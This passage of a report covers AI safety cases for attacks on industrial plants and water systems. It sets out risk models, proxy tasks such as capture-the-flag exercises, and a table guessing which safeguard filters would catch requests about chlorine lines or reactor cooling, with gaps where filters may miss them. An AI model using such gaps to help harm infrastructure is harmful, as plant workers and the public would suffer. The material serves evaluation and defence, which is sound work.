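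A risk model in the template combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack, are "capture the flag" exercises in which the AI model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. The AI model counts as safe if it can't raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

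A developer that copied this example unchanged would create a testing gap, because the target is infrastructure but nothing in the exercises depends on how infrastructure works. The skill levels are also a problem because they measure only hacking. An expert hacker who learned from a model how to overcome a plant's protection would be much more dangerous but wouldn't move up the scale.

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. For industrial attacks, which risk model is easiest depends on what the attacker already has. A hacker may need only process knowledge, while a plant worker may need only hacking skills, so an AI model's failure to help one of them is weak evidence that it can't help the other. The table gives three risk models that a developer could add to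 the template.

| Attacker | Method and target | Proxy task | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled hackers with no process engineer | Cause a toxic release at a plant with a separate safety system | Identify and reach a dangerous condition in a realistic simulated plant, working from its engineering files | The same hackers with the internet only, and with a human engineer |
| A plant worker with no hacking skills | Alter the controls of a process the worker already understands | Change the control program of a test plant without setting off an alarm | Similar workers with the internet only |
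| A low-skilled group | Cut off water by interfering with exposed controllers | Disrupt a simulated waterworks for a stated period | Similar people with ordinary software and public manuals |

The proxy tasks should run on isolated equipment, and the developer should keep the detailed results confidential. A process engineer should judge whether the outcome would have been dangerous at a real plant. Evaluators should also give the model tools made for industrial equipment, because such tools greatly improved models' scores on substation tasks in *CritBench*.

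The top claim could read: "Releasing this model to the public does not create an unacceptable risk of cyber-physical harm." The three risk models would support it, together with a claim that the domains cover the whole path:

> The cyber, CBRN and other assessments together cover every stage of each listed path, from entry to physical consequence. A named team has assessed each stage. No team's conclusion relies on an obstacle that the model could remove using skills another team assesses. The model's combined effect on the whole path is acceptable, counting deaths, injuries and people left without an essential service.

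The last sentence is necessary because effects on different stages multiply, as in the earlier worked estimate. If the cyber team reported a doubling and the process engineers a tripling, management might accept both figures without noticing that the combined increase is sixfold.

Two of the hazard analyses that Goemans and colleagues mention could help support the coverage claim. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, analysts work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances. This second method is particularly suitable here because a false command from an intruder is as dangerous as the same command from a faulty controller.

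The template separates conventional attacks, which the developer lists and tests, from novel ones, which the developer can only watch for after releasing the model. Attacks on industrial plants belong on the list because they have happened for well over a decade. Monitoring would be a poor substitute for testing, because a gas release may be over before anyone connects it with a model, and withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't help the people who breathed the gas. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all.

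### When the model is too capable

The template is for an inability argument, which is no longer convincing for the early stages with models as capable as Astra or Mythos Preview. Whether models can defeat a whole plant's protection remains untested, so the developer should assume that the model can help at that stage until there is evidence that it can't.

The safety case then has to show that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google judges this by factors such as how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and whether other public models are equally capable but less protected. It also considers how often related incidents have happened. If people have seldom tried to misuse models in a particular way, weaker safeguards may be enough.

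This last factor could mislead an assessor about attacks on plants. If the model supplies the process knowledge that less scrupulous groups have lacked, the low number of past attacks is a poor guide to the future. An assessor should treat that low number as reassuring only if the obstacle that prevented more attacks will remain after the model's release.

### Do the safeguards fit the assignment?

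If the developer makes its CBRN team responsible for toxic releases, it needs to know whether the CBRN safeguards would detect someone preparing one. Anthropic publishes enough about its safeguards to allow a partial check.

Anthropic's filters for the most dangerous weapons are unlikely to help much against cyber-physical attacks. In a 2025 report on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which target help with CBRN weapons, Anthropic found that real-time filters substantially increased the time and skill needed to extract harmful information. But that finding is about requests concerning weapons, and an attacker asking about a plant's valves may never mention one. Anthropic also built a filter that separates questions about developing nuclear weapons from harmless conversations about nuclear energy, medicine and policy. It could easily classify a question about a power station's cooling system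 as harmless.

The cyber filters are a much better fit because they explicitly ban cyber-physical sabotage. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and responds differently to each. But Anthropic notes that some uses that overlap with cybersecurity fall outside these filters. A reviewer should find out whether questions about industrial processes are among those uses.

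The rules also differ between models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* applies only to those two model classes and gives mass data theft and ransomware as examples of prohibited use. A safety case for one model can't rely on a list of blocked uses written for another.

The usage policy has the broadest coverage. It bans compromising critical infrastructure, and Anthropic (2025) added a section on malicious attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. The policy gives the company grounds to act against a customer, but a filter, an employee or an outsider has to notice the misuse first.

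The table shows how these safeguards would probably treat five requests, judging from Anthropic's descriptions. Only a test could confirm it.

| Request | Cyber filters | Weapons filters | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a waterworks' pumps without permission | Should block | Unlikely to react | Forbids |
| Check a plant's safety controllers for its owner | May block, despite the legitimate purpose | Unlikely to react | Allows |
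| Explain how pressure builds up in a chlorine line | Probably allow | Probably allow | Forbids only if the purpose is harmful |
| Explain how a power reactor is cooled | Probably allow | Probably allow, as a question about energy | Forbids only if the purpose is harmful |
| Make a nerve agent | Unlikely to react | Should block | Forbids |

The two questions about pressure and cooling are the difficult ones. Blocking them would inconvenience many engineers and students but stop few attackers, since much of the answer is in textbooks. Asking such questions while also trying to enter somebody else's control network may be a more useful sign of danger. To notice this combination, a developer has to look at the whole conversation or account instead of judging each message alone. Google lists monitoring, account moderation and user verification among its possible safeguards, and all three could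 help.

A developer could test which safeguards cover cyber-physical attacks by having process engineers write a series of requests that follows the path from intrusion to physical harm, then recording which safeguard triggers at each stage. If only the cyber filters trigger, the cyber team should be responsible for the safeguards, even if the CBRN team estimates the casualties.

### Defences outside the developer's control

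Better protection at the plants would reduce the risk from every model. The Frontier Model Forum calls such measures "societal safeguards" because they work outside the model and the service through which people use it.

Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) describes a federal pilot that offers Texas water utilities security assessments, practical help with repairs and new defensive tools. The state has more than 7,400 public water systems. Sabin's *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (2026) reports that the pilot began on 31 August and runs for six months, and that the tools are free to utilities. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the 13 companies providing services, so some AI developers are contributing to a defence that they don't control. Lessons from the pilot will inform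 a possible expansion to other states.

Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky think the pilot is well intentioned but does not address the underlying causes. In CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), they point out that the Environmental Protection Agency has no clear authority to impose broad cybersecurity requirements on water systems. The agency tried to extend existing rules to cybersecurity in 2023 but withdrew the attempt after opposition and legal challenges. About 45,000 American systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many lack the money and staff to protect themselves.

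Help is spreading beyond Texas. By late November, a separate effort was offering free cybersecurity assistance to utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). But an offer of help is weak evidence for a safety case. A developer would need to know how many utilities had accepted it, whether they had disconnected exposed controllers, and whether the protection would last as long as the model remained available. A model released worldwide can also help someone attack a waterworks in a country with no such programme.

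### How the safety case can fail

Most failures leave traces that a reviewer can find in the documents.

| Failure | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Each team relies on the other | The cyber assessment refers toxic effects to the CBRN team, whose assessment refers hacking back to the cyber team, and neither contains a result for the whole path | One document for the scenario, signed by its lead |
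| Tests stop at network access | The last milestone is a password, a hidden piece of text or control of an office network | A test that ends with a change in a physical process |
| Nobody with process knowledge scored the severity | The score is "medium" or a sum of money, with no mention of how much chemical is on site, how it could escape or who lives nearby | A score with written reasons from a process engineer |
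| The safeguards match a different risk | Testers tried to obtain weapon recipes, but the safety case cites the results for an attack on a plant | Tests with requests drawn from the path itself |
| The case counts a defence that may disappear | It cites a lapsed regulation or a temporary pilot | Evidence that the defence is in place, and a date for checking again |
| The lead has no authority | The lead's objections appear in the minutes, but the release went ahead without an answer to them | A rule that the release waits for the lead's signature |

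The first failure can be hard to spot because each document looks complete. A reviewer should follow every cross-reference until it reaches a test result or a reasoned estimate. If the references lead back to where they started, nobody has assessed the path.

A severity score can also be too low even when the reasoning behind it seems sound. A cyber specialist may know that a plant has relief valves and assume that they make a release impossible, which was not true at Texas City. Recognising that danger takes someone who understands the equipment connected to the valves.

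### A reviewer's checklist

1. Which person is responsible for the whole path, and can that person delay a release?
2. Does the case describe at least one attack from entry to physical consequence, with a stated attacker and target?
3. Which test result or reasoned estimate supports each stage, and for which version of the model?
4. Do the tests include attackers who already have one of the two main skills, hacking or process engineering, and lack the other?
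5. Did a process engineer estimate the consequence, including injuries and loss of essential services?
6. Has anyone calculated the model's combined effect on all the stages?
7. Which safeguard responded when testers made requests from each stage of the path?
8. Which outside defences does the case rely on, and when did somebody last confirm that they were working?
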